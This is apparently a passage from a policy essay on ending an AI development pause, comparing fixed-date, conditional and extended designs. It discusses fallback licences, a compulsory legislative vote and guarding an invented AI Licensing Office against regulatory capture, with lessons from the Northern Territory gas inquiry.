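| How the pause ends | Pause ends | Regulatory gap | Progress during the gap, in years at the old pace | If the rules never arrive |
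|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, month 24 | Month 24 | 12 months | 4 | The gap never closes |
| When the rules are in force | Month 36 | None | None | The ban never ends |
| In month 24, with one six-month extension | Month 30 | 6 months | 2.8 | The gap starts in month 30 and never closes |

With the fixed date, companies may train models of any size for a year while the Office is still learning to test the old ones. The six-month extension halves this gap but reduces the progress made during it by less than a third, because computing power keeps building up during the extension. The condition prevents the gap but means another year without new models.

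A fallback licence improves the two designs with dates. It would start in month 24 or month 30, leaving no gap by the strict count, although its controls would be cruder than the full rules. It improves the conditional design less, because there it matters only if a court or a later legislature ends the ban early.

### A gap or a ban that never ends

A simple calculation helps with choosing between these designs. Let *L* be the number of months by which the rules are late, *e* the length of the extension up to that delay, *B* the harm from each extra month of the ban and *G* the harm from each month of the gap. The total harm is

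*eB* + (*L* − *e*)*G*.

The extension should cover the whole delay if a month of the gap is worse than a month of the ban, and there should be no extension if the ban is worse. A capped extension is the best choice only if the harms change over time or the cap makes the regulator work faster. For example, the ban might do more harm each month as foreign competitors catch up.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on *B* and *G* for AI. The main argument for giving more weight to the gap is that some of its harm would be permanent, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. By contrast, a legislature can end an overlong ban at any time. But California's legislature could have ended its ban at any point in 50 years, and people are unlikely to lobby for a technology they never saw, even if they would have gained from it.

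A compulsory vote, like the one in month 48, is a reasonable answer. The ban would continue if legislators voted to keep it or failed to agree, so the vote could not accidentally create a gap in oversight. But they would have to debate the ban in public with the panel's list of unfinished work in front of them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive rules, with periodic review, as the normal approach to emerging technologies. For advanced AI, the best combination is probably an exit condition that the country's own regulator can meet, a compulsory vote if the regulator hasn't met it, and a fallback licence. The case for this combination would be weaker in a country pausing alone while its competitors continued, because each month of delay would do more harm and might not make anyone safer.

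### Keeping the regulator independent

The conditional design gives companies a reason to want the rules finished, but also to want them weak. A new regulator may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable, particularly if its staff hope to work in that industry later. Ritchie called this *regulatory capture* and considered it one of the hardest risks for a government to manage.

The Northern Territory's inquiry made 58 recommendations about distrust of government and its ability to regulate the industry. In response, the Territory moved environmental regulation of the industry away from the minister responsible for promoting it. Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously, and companies' incident reports had to be published immediately. Courts could excuse people who sued in the public interest from paying the other side's legal costs.

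Third parties also gained the right to *merits review*, in which a tribunal reconsiders whether a decision was right. In ordinary judicial review, a court considers only whether it was lawful. The Northern Territory Government's *Action item 14.24* lists the recommendation to grant this right as completed by an act of December 2022. In 2025 the Territory's parliament removed the right for petroleum, planning and water decisions. The government said in *Petroleum, Planning and Water Legislation Amendment Bill passed* (2025) that this would give businesses the confidence to invest. Davis, in *Dissenting Report*, a minority opinion from a later parliamentary inquiry into pipelines, objected that it left Aboriginal landowners with only judicial review, which is expensive.

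So the government had undone one of the inquiry's conditions before the first gas reached Darwin. An AI act could make the readiness certificate lapse if the legislature removed listed safeguards, such as outsiders' right to challenge a licence. A later legislature could repeal that provision too, but it would have to do so openly.

Regulatory capture would be a greater danger for the invented AI Licensing Office, because five companies pay for it and employ most of the people qualified to work there. The act could bar reviewers from joining a developer for two years after they leave, but a long bar would also put off good applicants. A safeguard with less of a drawback is to have outside researchers plant hidden faults in the trial models, since a reviewer who has become too lenient will start to miss them.

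Capture can produce strict rules as well as lenient ones. Large developers might welcome a licence so expensive that no small competitor could afford one, much as existing distillers benefited from the limit on new plants in 1933. Campaigners who want a permanent ban could also try to fill the readiness panel with people who would never certify anything. The panel's duty to list what is missing helps guard against this, because outsiders can see whether the panel keeps adding demands after the Office has met the earlier ones.
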